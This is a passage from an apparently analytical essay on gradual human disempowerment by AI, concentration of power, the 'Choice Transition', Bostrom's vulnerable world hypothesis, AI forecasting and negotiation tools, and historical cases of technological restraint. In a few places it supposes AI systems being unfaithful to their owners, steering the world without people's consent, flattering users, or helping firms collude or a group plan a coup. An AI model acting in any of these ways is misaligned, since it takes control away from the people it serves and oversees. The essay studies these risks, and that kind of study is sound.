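These results depend heavily on the fixed cost of repression. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that this cost is fixed because a state needs trained security forces however much it automates, and that AI surveillance could make repression cheaper. In the model, owners also act together and care only about their income. Real governments have responded in different ways. Mexico repressed miners who feared that machines would replace them, while US authorities met the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943 with new ways of compensating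 workers.

The model helps show how democracy could fail after automation, but it supports only part of the case for gradual disempowerment. In the model, workers lose their influence to other people, the owners, who remain firmly in charge.

### Who would still be in charge

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that power would probably end up with a few people rather than with nobody. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax those wages. The essay also argues that the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies have little reason to let competition ruin them, since honest AI advisers could warn them and help them negotiate. It estimates that everyone being disempowered while AI systems work as intended is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or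 a catastrophe caused by AI systems with the wrong aims.

Kulveit and colleagues discuss a reply by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who doubts that owning capital would protect people for long. European aristocrats owned much of the wealth when industrialization began, yet they lost their dominance to people who understood the new economy better. Owners who cannot follow what their AI systems do might likewise keep legal title but lose control. The comparison is reasonable, but the aristocrats lost to rivals who wanted power for themselves, and an AI system that faithfully served its owner would not be such a rival. Millidge's argument is therefore strongest if AI systems are at least slightly unfaithful.

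The two outcomes would be similarly bad for most people. But a small group that controlled the AI economy could still steer it, though perhaps in a terrible direction for everybody else, while nobody could steer it if competition had removed control even from that group.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that handing decisions to AI could be good for people if the AI is competent and well motivated, and that a slow problem leaves time to respond. The first point is right about outcomes, but people who cannot take those decisions back can only hope that the AI stays well motivated. The extra time helps only if people still have the means to respond when the problem becomes obvious.

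The economist Tyler Cowen asks in *Gradual Empowerment?*, on Marginal Revolution, when humans were ever in control. He expects AI to remain decentralized, since people are already copying advanced models cheaply, and he sees no reason for AI systems in China and America to collude against humanity. He points out that an individual has almost no bargaining power against a society that unites against him, but that societies hardly ever do this.

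Cowen is right that cheap AI could spread ownership, which would weaken the case considerably. His point about collusion does not answer the argument, because rival companies can each replace their staff without any agreement between them. An individual is safe partly because the laws that protect him also protect millions of others, who can defend those laws together, so his example does not cover the case where all of them lose their bargaining power at once.

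Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in these scenarios hardly react. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes disempowerment worse, but little that would slow it. Jedlička expects displaced workers to organize, and notes that many of them will be skilled professionals who are good at organizing. Others may defend AI because they come to depend on it for income. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union, China and the United States have different institutions. He uses the term *social singularity* for the point at which the expectation of powerful AI provokes a reaction strong enough to change how AI develops.

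This is a good objection to any forecast of a smooth decline. But the screenwriters' strike succeeded because studios still needed scripts, so resistance is most likely to succeed early, before most people have lost much. Jedlička allows that the gradual scenarios could hold for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed revolt could strengthen those in power.

### What to measure

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose measuring who has the power to settle a decision. A group is *decisive* if its agreement is enough to settle the decision, and a *minimal coalition* is a decisive group that would lose this power if any member left. On a five-person committee that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten. If AI systems take two of the seats, every minimal coalition still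 includes a person, but only one consists entirely of people. If AI systems take a third seat, they can settle decisions without any person's agreement.

In the model's extreme case, a single minimal coalition decides everything. That coalition could be one human dictator, so the researcher has to look at who belongs to it as well as its size. Moon and Boudreaux also warn that AI can gain power without a seat by choosing which options reach the people who vote, and a count of seats would miss this.

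Individual users are easier to study. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the assistant might distort a user's picture of reality, replace the user's own values or lead the user to act against them. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common in those about personal matters such as relationships. Even a low rate can affect many people because use is so widespread. Still, bad advice to individuals is a different problem from a population's loss of bargaining power, which *Who's in Charge?* describes as more permanent and structural.

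Culture may be the hardest area to measure. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people judge cultural change by values that come from their culture, so if AI gradually changed those values, people might never feel they had lost anything. This could be true, but if contentment counts as evidence of the loss, the claim is nearly impossible to refute. Researchers would have to measure something other than satisfaction, such as how much of what people read and watch comes from AI.

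Labour's share of income, the obvious economic indicator, can mislead. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in all twelve industrialized economies it examined, labour's share is above the level at which wages would be highest, so new technology could lower the share while raising wages. The paper also warns of political dangers if workers own little of the capital. Labour's share is more informative when tracked alongside who owns the capital and how governments treat people who have neither work nor wealth.

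| Trend | What would support the thesis | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Wages lose importance and a small group owns most capital | Wide ownership or transfers preserve most people's share of spending |
| Public spending | Governments tax AI companies and cut schools and health care | Governments tax AI companies and keep investing in people |
| Decisions | More bodies can act without any person's agreement | People keep the power to block and reverse decisions, and use it |
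| Politics | Governments ignore large majorities without losing office | People whose work nobody needs still win new protections |

If human influence depends on human work, governments will treat people worse as they need them less, even where everyone can still vote. AI has not yet spread far enough in any democracy to test this prediction. A fall in labour's share of income would not be enough to confirm the view, because nearly everyone in the dispute expects automation to cause one.

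## The view that the capacity to steer has yet to be built

Theorists of gradual disempowerment fear that people will lose influence they now have. *On the emergence of history's reins* (Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas, 2024) is about influence that nobody has had so far. Douglas, who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, and Cotton-Barratt think humans steer well on small and medium scales, as when they construct a building or run a vaccination campaign, but seldom try to steer on the largest scale and often fail when they do. They expect this to change eventually, through a process they call the *Choice Transition*, though not necessarily with most people doing the choosing.

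### A force that chooses its successors

Ten billion years ago, physics would have explained most of what was happening in the universe. Ten million years ago, evolution would have best explained events on Earth, and ten thousand years ago, as farming spread, the best explanation would also have included culture. Each of these forces gave rise to the next without foresight. Early culture was almost as blind as evolution, since people made cheese long before anyone knew about bacteria.

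Because humans can look ahead, deliberate steering could be the first force able to determine which forces succeed it. If it were strong enough, it could keep its position by controlling which new forces emerge, including any that grow out of it. It would not need to control everything. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think even a pre-industrial society could in principle have steered this way while nature still determined much of what happened to its people.

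The transition requires a person, group or machine with enough power to act on a global scale. That actor must also foresee and shape new forces, care about the long run, and coordinate well enough to carry out a plan. The world falls far short of this because people understand little about the long-run effects of what they do, many care more about the near future, and conflict and market failures keep them from getting what they jointly want. The framers of the US constitution, the abolitionists and the communists all tried to shape the world on a large scale, some with significant success. But Cotton-Barratt and Douglas observe that the number and competence of a project's supporters do not explain its results very well, and that all such projects had important consequences nobody expected.

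Much of what shapes the world is therefore unchosen. For example, many people like to eat meat, and markets have turned that preference into factory farming, which many people find repugnant. Alexander's Moloch is roughly this kind of unchosen force, and the Choice Transition would be its final decline.

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think a Choice Transition is very likely at some point. That likelihood depends heavily on whether the transition would be permanent. Suppose there is a 5% chance each century that someone gains the power to steer, and nobody ever loses it. After fifty centuries, the chance that someone is steering is about 92%. If whoever is steering also has a 5% chance each century of losing control, the chance never rises above 50%. No empire or ideology has yet held on to power permanently, so the case for permanence depends on future technology making that possible. Cotton-Barratt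 and Douglas also allow that foresight might never catch up with the world's growing complexity, which is close to Haff's view of the technosphere.

### How AI could help or hinder

AI could help people understand how their actions affect the future and find plans that work. It could also make agreements easier to make. The world's 195 countries form 18,915 pairs that might have something to settle, far more than diplomats can attend to. AI assistants could negotiate on the countries' behalf and bring back drafts for approval. Rivals could reveal secrets to AI negotiators created for a single deal and deleted afterwards, and AI inspectors could check that each side kept its promises without revealing anything else.

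AI systems might also do the steering themselves, with or without people's consent. Or automation could concentrate power in a few people, because rulers would depend less on workers and could manage a large territory without relying on deputies they don't trust. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas also describe a more benign route to concentrated power, in which voters entrust more to their leaders because better tools let voters express what they want and hold leaders to it.

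AI could also make steering harder. Companies can serve their owners' and employees' values partly because their competitors are inefficient and are run by people with consciences. Competitors run by AI might be more efficient and have no conscience, which would leave companies less room to pursue anything except growth. And if AI automates research, the world could move very quickly from having nobody in control to having somebody in control.

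Cotton-Barratt and Douglas hope that a broad coalition can gain the capacity to steer before any single actor seizes control. They think this is probably not feasible today but may become feasible. They are therefore more positive about AI that improves people's understanding and coordination than about AI progress in general. This preference is an example of differential technology development.

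### Singletons, black balls and the long reflection

Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) describes a singleton as a world order that could prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major matters such as taxation and territory. It could solve global coordination problems such as arms races, and it could contain many independent agents, as a liberal democracy does. Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form eventually, because human organization has grown from bands of hunter-gatherers to states and international institutions. But a singleton need not care about the long run, so it could exist without a Choice Transition. A society could also go through a Choice Transition without solving all of its internal coordination problems.

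Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gives a reason for wanting stronger coordination. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Nuclear weapons are grey because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If a piece of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough, any science student might have been able to destroy a city.

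According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, technology will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves the *semi-anarchic default condition*. In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing even things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose, and the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems. People also have diverse motives, and a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

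If one person in a million wanted to use such a weapon and could not be deterred, there would be more than 8,000 of them worldwide. Police who stopped 99% would still miss about 80. Persuading half of the would-be attackers to change their minds might also achieve little. Suppose it takes between 1 and 10,000 attackers to devastate civilization, and the number is equally likely to fall between 1 and 10, 10 and 100, 100 and 1,000, or 1,000 and 10,000. Cutting the number of attackers from 10,000 to 5,000 would then reduce the chance of devastation only from 100% to about 92%.

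Bostrom concludes that general protection would require extremely effective preventive policing within states and strong global governance. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears cameras and microphones around their neck, and AI alerts officers to suspicious activity. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. States would have to build the system beforehand because they might have only hours or days to respond to a dangerous discovery. He acknowledges that it could help despots, and suggests a design that works only when several independent bodies give permission. He does not say whether states should build it, all things considered.

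Bostrom's argument is persuasive for technologies that are cheap, destructive and hard to defend against, but nobody knows whether such a technology can be invented. Surveillance is also a poor remedy for a dangerous arms race, as he accepts, because the states conducting the surveillance are the danger. A world that adopted both safeguards and survived could still develop without a long-run aim.

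The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill ask what people should do once they are safe. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) puts the risk of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. He wants humanity to make itself secure first, then enter a *long reflection* to work out what kind of future would be best. In interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill imagines perhaps ten billion people debating such questions for 10,000 years, and elsewhere suggests a million years. He points out that even Aristotle defended slavery, and expects that people today are making similarly serious moral errors. He would let AI offer arguments but thinks it would be reckless to simply tell it to find out what is right and do it.

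| Idea | What it is | Does it need a single top agency? | Does it need long-run aims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice Transition | A change in what mainly shapes the future | No | Yes |
| Singleton | A kind of world order | Yes | No |
| Vulnerable world hypothesis | A claim about what some invention will do unless governance becomes much stronger | No, although one could provide the governance | No |
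| Long reflection | A recommended period of thought before irreversible decisions | No | Yes |

Of these, only the long reflection is a recommendation. It would still require a good deal of power, because someone would have to stop an impatient minority from settling other planets before the debate was over.

### Power over whom

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the writer C. S. Lewis argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is the power of some people over others. If one generation could make its descendants whatever it pleased, the descendants would be weaker than their ancestors, even with wonderful machines, because the ancestors would have decided how they used those machines. Lewis called the rulers of such an age the Conditioners. On this view, a claim that humanity has learned to steer would hide a transfer of power from the many to the few, and from future people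 to those alive now.

Lewis added that the Conditioners would decide what kind of conscience people have, so they could not rely on conscience to make that decision. They would have only their impulses to guide them, and those come from heredity and circumstance. Blind forces would then be in control again, through the people who thought they had mastered those forces.

In a LessWrong discussion of *The Choice Transition*, a co-author replied that Lewis had influenced the essay, but that the Choice Transition is a broader and less categorically negative idea than his. The reply is fair, because a coalition could choose to leave its descendants' values alone, and Lewis's point about impulses applies only to rulers who reject every inherited moral standard. His point about power is harder to answer, because a steering force that prevents others from displacing it necessarily limits what later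 people can do. Some of these limits, such as a constitutional ban on slavery, are easy to defend, but future people have no vote on any of them.

### Knowledge that no centre has

The economist Friedrich Hayek raised a different difficulty in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Much of the knowledge an economy needs is about particular times and places and is scattered among millions of people. A shipping agent, for example, may know which ship is about to sail half empty. Prices let people act on such knowledge without anyone collecting it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin. A central planner would have to gather all these facts and keep them up to date.

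AI can process far more information than the planners of Hayek's day could, but it can't collect what people have not recorded or will discover only by trying something. This limit is a strong objection to a steering power that chooses products and occupations for everyone. It is a much weaker objection to general rules, which Hayek favoured. The governments that banned chlorofluorocarbons did not need to know how each refrigerator maker would replace them. However, a Choice Transition also requires someone to anticipate new forces, and the relevant knowledge may not exist yet, even scattered among many people. Hayek's argument is therefore much weaker against ruling out particular dangers than against choosing society's overall direction.

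### Errors that last

Competition between states can force unwelcome choices on them, but it can also correct their mistakes. If one state adopts a ruinous economic system, others may overtake it, its people may leave, and reformers can point to a better example abroad. Bostrom notes that these protections would not work in a bad singleton, which might remain stable forever. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas accept that a Choice Transition would probably never be reversed and could well commit humanity permanently to one set of values.

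In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill responds by proposing a way station he calls *viatopia*, a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. The long reflection is one version of it. He rejects designing a perfect society because past designs look terrible to later generations. He also thinks that solving urgent problems one at a time, which the philosopher Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering", will not be enough when superintelligent AI creates many huge problems at once. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, he compares his approach to the US Constitutional Convention, which he sees as having fixed a process for making decisions rather than a particular outcome.

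The convention did lock in some outcomes, however. The constitution prevented Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and no amendment could change that clause before then. Even now, no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. These concessions helped the delegates agree, and a coalition negotiating a Choice Transition would probably have to make concessions too. MacAskill also wants the structures of viatopia to be hard to overturn, which would make their flaws hard to correct.

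Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, doubts that keeping options open protects against the worst futures. He argues that if careful and compassionate people are in charge after a long reflection, they will already have averted most of the danger. He worries more that events will pass a point of no return by accident, before such people gain control.

### Many choosers

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas answer some of these objections by noting that a Choice Transition does not require a single chooser. People with different aims could make most decisions separately and act together only to prevent outcomes that nobody wants. An informed liberal democracy might qualify. Such an arrangement would leave knowledge dispersed, as Hayek wanted, and let societies learn from one another's mistakes. It would still need enough shared power to stop an outsider from taking over, making it close to a loosely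 organized singleton. It would also be harder to achieve, because the participants would have to agree and to foresee how their actions would interact. Its success would therefore depend largely on whether tools for foresight and agreement work and on who gets to use them.

AI has improved quickly at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate records. The comparison used human forecasts from 2024. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, and the gap was not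 statistically significant.

Some of this success may come from following other people's forecasts. *The Copier Line* found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market prices they were shown, and none demonstrably did better. *Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, disputes that AI has reached parity, saying that AI has not equalled superforecasters in Good Judgment's work for clients. But it calls the sample small, and Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters.

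Cheap AI forecasts could make foresight more widely available even if they are no better than the best human ones. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that a human superforecast can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while one AI start-up needs ten minutes and charges a few dollars. The same article describes the first AI victory in the Metaculus Cup, in September 2026, but the contest covers only four months. AI forecasters have not existed long enough for a rigorous test over several years, let alone the 10 to 20 years that Karnofsky had in mind. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) suggests that working out how to use accurate forecasts may now be harder than producing them.

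The best-tested tool for finding agreement is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere presented in 2024. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how members of a small group first write their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system then counts these predicted rankings as votes. Members rank the leading statements themselves and criticize the winner, and the system writes a revised version. A full round takes about 15 minutes.

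Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements represented majorities and minorities in proportion to their size, but the revised ones gave minorities too much weight. Tessler and colleagues think the machine's main promise is its speed and scale, because it is hard to give very many people both an equal say and time to think. The experiments did not test whether people would keep an agreement that required sacrifices, because participants only had to approve a statement.

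Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes fast facilitation of this kind as fairly feasible. High-stakes negotiation is much harder, because it needs both stronger security than exists today and AI delegates that serve their users' real interests instead of flattering them.

Whoever has the best negotiating tools might also get most of the benefit. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), larger AI models got better deals than smaller ones from the same family, both as buyers and as sellers. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that more capable models captured more of the available gains and more reliably avoided contracts that would leave them worse off. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), however, found no consistent link between a model's size and its performance. But if more capable models do get better deals,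 a poor country using a cheap AI delegate could reach more agreements than before and still fall further behind a rich one.

Rivals may need confidential tools to reach an agreement, but Forethought warns that the same tools could help AI companies collude against the public or help a small group plan a coup.

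## Has restraint held when the incentive was strong?

Societies fairly often give up useful technologies, as everyone in this dispute accepts. But Barnett and colleagues argue that societies cannot forgo a technology that brings quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages. On their account, some countries could give up nuclear power because they lost little by doing so. Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, draws the opposite conclusion from much the same history in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Grace guesses that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces they face are "feebler than commonly thought".

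One of her examples is that US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also points to large gains that people neglected. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing some 300,000 Americans a year. The delay suggests that a huge benefit to the public isn't always enough to bring a technology into use, though it wasn't a case of restraint, because nobody had decided against penicillin.

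### Finding the cases

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. The definition excludes a company that drops a product because it might blow up the company's own factory, since a determinist can easily explain self-interested restraint. Researchers looked for candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and reading. Jeffrey Heninger investigated three in detail: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists about a dozen more that the project had not investigated, including airships, nanotechnology and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

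Matthijs Maas has a much longer list, with about 160 candidate cases by his count. Many need further study, and his ratings of how strong the restraint was are subjective. The examples in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) include a 10-gigaton bomb that physicist Edward Teller proposed but nobody built, and mechanized sawmills, which English investors avoided for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

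Both lists contain only cases chosen because they looked like restraint, so neither can show how often restraint happens. Some entries also look weak. Maas includes the Tokugawa ban on firearms, although Japanese villagers kept their guns. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to drivers who thought petrol cars were more masculine, but batteries of the time also stored far less energy than a tank of petrol.

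Maas argues that the historical record also undercounts restraint, because weapons that states considered and dropped are much less well known than those they built. When a state drops a project because of its risks, later observers tend to assume that it would never have worked. This is a good reason to expect that cases of restraint are missing from the record, but it doesn't show whether those cases involved strong incentives.

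### Geoengineering

Heninger studied one form of geoengineering, putting reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the Earth. No country has tried it, although AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that it would cost $1–10 billion a year and bring the world benefits of roughly $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century.

Until 2006, scientists treated geoengineering research as taboo and published only one or two papers on it a year. Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, then broke the taboo with an article, and by 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 a year. Outdoor experiments have made less progress. Most climate scientists oppose geoengineering, governments rarely fund research on it, and environmental groups campaign against each proposed experiment.

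Harvard's SCoPEx project, for example, planned to release a few kilograms of material from a balloon over northern Sweden in 2021. According to AEI's *The Promise of Geoengineering*, the project's opponents included the activist Greta Thunberg and the Saami Council, which represents the Sámi people. The experiment never took place. Harvard Magazine's *Emergency Response to Climate Tipping Points* (2024) reported that the project had been suspended and that scientists had done no field experiments of this kind in the stratosphere.

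Large countries won't use a method that nobody has tested, and opponents resist the tests partly because nobody has shown the method to be safe. A few dozen committed people can therefore block a technology at this stage if everyone who might develop it needs scientists' approval. Some developers don't need it. Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat* describes how a start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons of sulphur dioxide over Mexico in April 2022. The balloons were far too few to affect the climate, and Mexico's government responded by announcing a ban.

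Heninger considers the risks of geoengineering much smaller than those of letting climate change continue. Many climate scientists disagree, so part of what he counts as resistance to temptation may be doubt that geoengineering is worth using.

### Nuclear power and its rising cost

Countries differ too much in their use of nuclear power for engineering alone to explain it. AI Impacts contrasts France, which gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors, with Italy, which closed all four of its plants by 1990. The French government launched its programme after the 1973 oil crisis without a public or parliamentary debate. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and again in 2011, after the Fukushima accident. Germany's government also decided after Fukushima to close its reactors, and the last ones shut in April 2023.

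The United States never decided to stop building nuclear reactors. Local protesters defeated a planned reactor at Bodega Bay, California, in the early 1960s, and similar protests grew into national organizations. These groups did not win a national ban, but regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Nobody in the country finished a reactor begun between 1978 and 2013. Heninger could not tell whether activists had intended this or whether regulators just had no reason to care about cost.

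To estimate what the United States gave up, he supposes that better regulation would make nuclear electricity $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal. If nuclear power replaced coal for a fifth of the country's electricity, or about 800 million megawatt-hours, the saving would be $16 billion a year. Cleaner air would also prevent up to 20,000 early deaths a year. For Germany, he cites an estimate that closing half of its reactors added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused 1,100 additional deaths. The benefits of lower accident risk and less nuclear waste were worth only $0.2 billion.

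Producers usually find cheaper ways to make something as they make more of it. *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017) found that the construction cost of American reactors fell by 23% each time the world's total nuclear capacity doubled, until that capacity reached 32 gigawatts. After that, the cost rose by 94% with each doubling. If building a plant cost $1,000 per kilowatt at the turning point, then three doublings later it would cost about $460 on the old trend and $7,300 on the new one.

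AI Impacts argues that opposition to new plants slowed learning by leaving engineers fewer plants to build and fewer chances to experiment. But lack of practice can explain why costs stopped falling, not why they rose. Lang did not study the causes. AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again* considers the best-documented cause to be new safety rules for plants already under construction. MIT's *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S.* attributes some of the excess cost to safety rules, but also reports that later plants built to an existing design cost more than the first, when learning should have made them cost less.

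The cost of building nuclear reactors did not have to rise. Lang found that South Korea's costs fell by a third with each doubling of world capacity, and the Roosevelt Institute's *Can China Break Nuclear Power’s Cost Curse* reports that China's fell sharply in the 2000s and then held steady. By contrast, the two newest American reactors cost around $15,000 per kilowatt, according to MIT, while most of those from the 1970s cost under $2,000 after adjusting for inflation.

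Nuclear power offers the United States little today partly because of how the country restrained it. This complicates the determinist explanation that countries gave up nuclear power because it offered them little. Someone who looks only at present costs will underestimate how strong the incentive originally was.

Even restraint that lasts for decades can turn out to be a delay. The Los Angeles Times' *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (2026) reports that Italy's Senate gave final approval in September 2026 to a law that prepares for a return to nuclear power. The law does not authorize any reactors yet. Italy had also never stopped using nuclear power entirely, since it imported large amounts of electricity from its neighbours' nuclear plants.

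### Vaccine challenge trials

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers wait for some participants to catch the disease by chance. In a *human challenge trial*, they deliberately expose vaccinated volunteers to it, which is much faster. AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) estimates that if researchers had finished preparing by July 2020, challenge trials of covid-19 vaccines would have taken two months. The actual final trials took four.

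If shortening the pandemic by two months had prevented a proportional share of the damage, the United States would have saved $0.8–1.8 trillion and around 100,000 lives. Comparing deaths before and after vaccination gives a lower estimate of about 20,000 lives. Both estimates assume that companies could also have produced the vaccines two months sooner. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites another study that estimated the time saved at one to eight months.

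In 166 countries, 38,000 people volunteered for covid challenge trials. The main obstacle was that ethics boards have to approve such trials. Congress created the American system of boards in 1974 after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Boards tend to be cautious because they may face disgrace if volunteers die in a trial they approved, but get little credit if a trial saves lives. Researchers cannot appeal their decisions. The first covid challenge trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

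### Who would have gained

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* reviews all three cases. Its main reason to doubt that they show strong resistance to temptation is that it is unclear who could have captured the gains. The benefits of cleaner air and a cooler planet spread across millions of people, most of whom do not decide whether to build a reactor or launch a fleet of aircraft. AI Impacts is unsure whether the real temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion.

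The lower figure seems more realistic for two of the cases. Heninger estimates that a large country would gain about $10 billion a year from geoengineering, a tiny fraction of the benefit to the world. The United States might have saved $16 billion a year on electricity, which is also a small sum for its economy. At 2% growth, it adds that much to its annual output in about ten days. A country would not fall far behind its rivals by giving up sums like these.

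The restraint on challenge trials is harder for determinists to explain. Heninger thinks that Pfizer or Moderna could have made billions of dollars more by selling a vaccine two months earlier, although the later review is less sure, because demand for vaccines was not changing quickly. The US government wanted vaccines sooner and paid companies to hurry. The gain would have been quick and enormous, but medical ethics still prevented the trials. However, the restraint lasted only a few months, ordinary trials were a slower substitute, and no rival country used challenge trials to get ahead.

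### Nuclear and biological weapons

Barnett and colleagues prefer to test this with nuclear weapons, which give a government a great deal of power that it does not have to share. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today, and no other country has acquired them since North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Maas counts about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned.

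Many of these states had a partial substitute for having their own nuclear weapons, because a nuclear-armed ally promised to protect them. The United States also pressured allies such as South Korea and Taiwan to stop. In a 1968 treaty, most countries promised not to build nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, which work fairly well because making the material for a bomb requires large plants. South Africa, which had no nuclear-armed ally to protect it, built six bombs and then dismantled them around 1990, as the threats it had feared receded and apartheid was ending.

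This record supports determinists about invention, since nobody prevented the development of the atomic bomb and every great power acquired it. It also shows that a society can forgo an overwhelming military technology for decades and keep its wealth and independence, as Japan, Germany and Sweden have done.

The ban on biological weapons shows what can happen when nobody checks compliance. The 1972 convention prohibits developing or stockpiling these weapons but provides no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft it, signed it, and then greatly expanded a secret programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

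Countries had less military incentive to build biological weapons than nuclear ones, because germs act slowly and can spread to the attacker's own side. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the 1972 treaty banning them. The Soviet Union pursued them anyway, partly because its officials suspected that the Americans were cheating too. A weak incentive therefore doesn't guarantee restraint if rivals cannot verify that the other side is complying.

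### Cloning, edited embryos and mirror life

Scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996. Thirty years later, nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a person. Barnett and colleagues discount this case because any advantage to a country would take so long to arrive. Grace finds it significant that countries have barely pursued human cloning or genetic modification, since either could make them more competitive and they have not explicitly coordinated to hold back.

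The long wait explains why governments haven't raced to clone scientists. It doesn't fully explain why clinics haven't sold cloning to rich customers, who would have a child within a year. Many countries ban the practice, but disgust and danger probably matter too. Most cloned animal embryos die, and some of the survivors are unhealthy. Most people who want children also have easier ways to have them.

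Restraint over editing embryos failed sooner. The gene-editing tool CRISPR dates from 2012, and in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had been able to break the norm in secret with a small team. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The punishment may have discouraged others, but demand for editing is also limited, because couples who want to avoid passing on a disease can usually choose among unedited embryos instead.

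Scientists are trying to act on *mirror life* before anyone can build it. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life on Earth uses only one form of each, building proteins from left-handed amino acids, for example. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses that normally keep bacteria in check. They called on researchers not to create one, and on funders not to pay for the attempt, unless compelling evidence showed that it would be safe. Some of the 38 had previously worked towards mirror life.

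The researchers thought building a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so they gave up little by holding back. Chemists can already make individual mirror molecules, which could be useful as drugs, without making a living mirror cell. The case shows that researchers can give up a prestigious goal when they become convinced it is dangerous. It doesn't yet show what a company or an army would do if it saw a large advantage in reaching that goal.

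### The cases compared

| Technology | Size and speed of the gain | Who captures it | Substitutes | Ease of detection | Capable actors | How long restraint has held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Possibly trillions of dollars a year, over decades | Mostly the whole world | Cutting emissions, at greater cost | Easy at full scale | Large states | 20 years since the research taboo ended |
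| Nuclear power | Billions of dollars a year per country, over decades | Electricity users and people who breathe cleaner air | Coal, gas, wind, solar and imports | Easy | Dozens of states | Almost 40 years in Italy, which is preparing to return |
| Challenge trials | Up to trillions of dollars, within months | Mostly the public, partly drug companies | Slower trials | Easy | Many companies and hospitals | Months, for covid |
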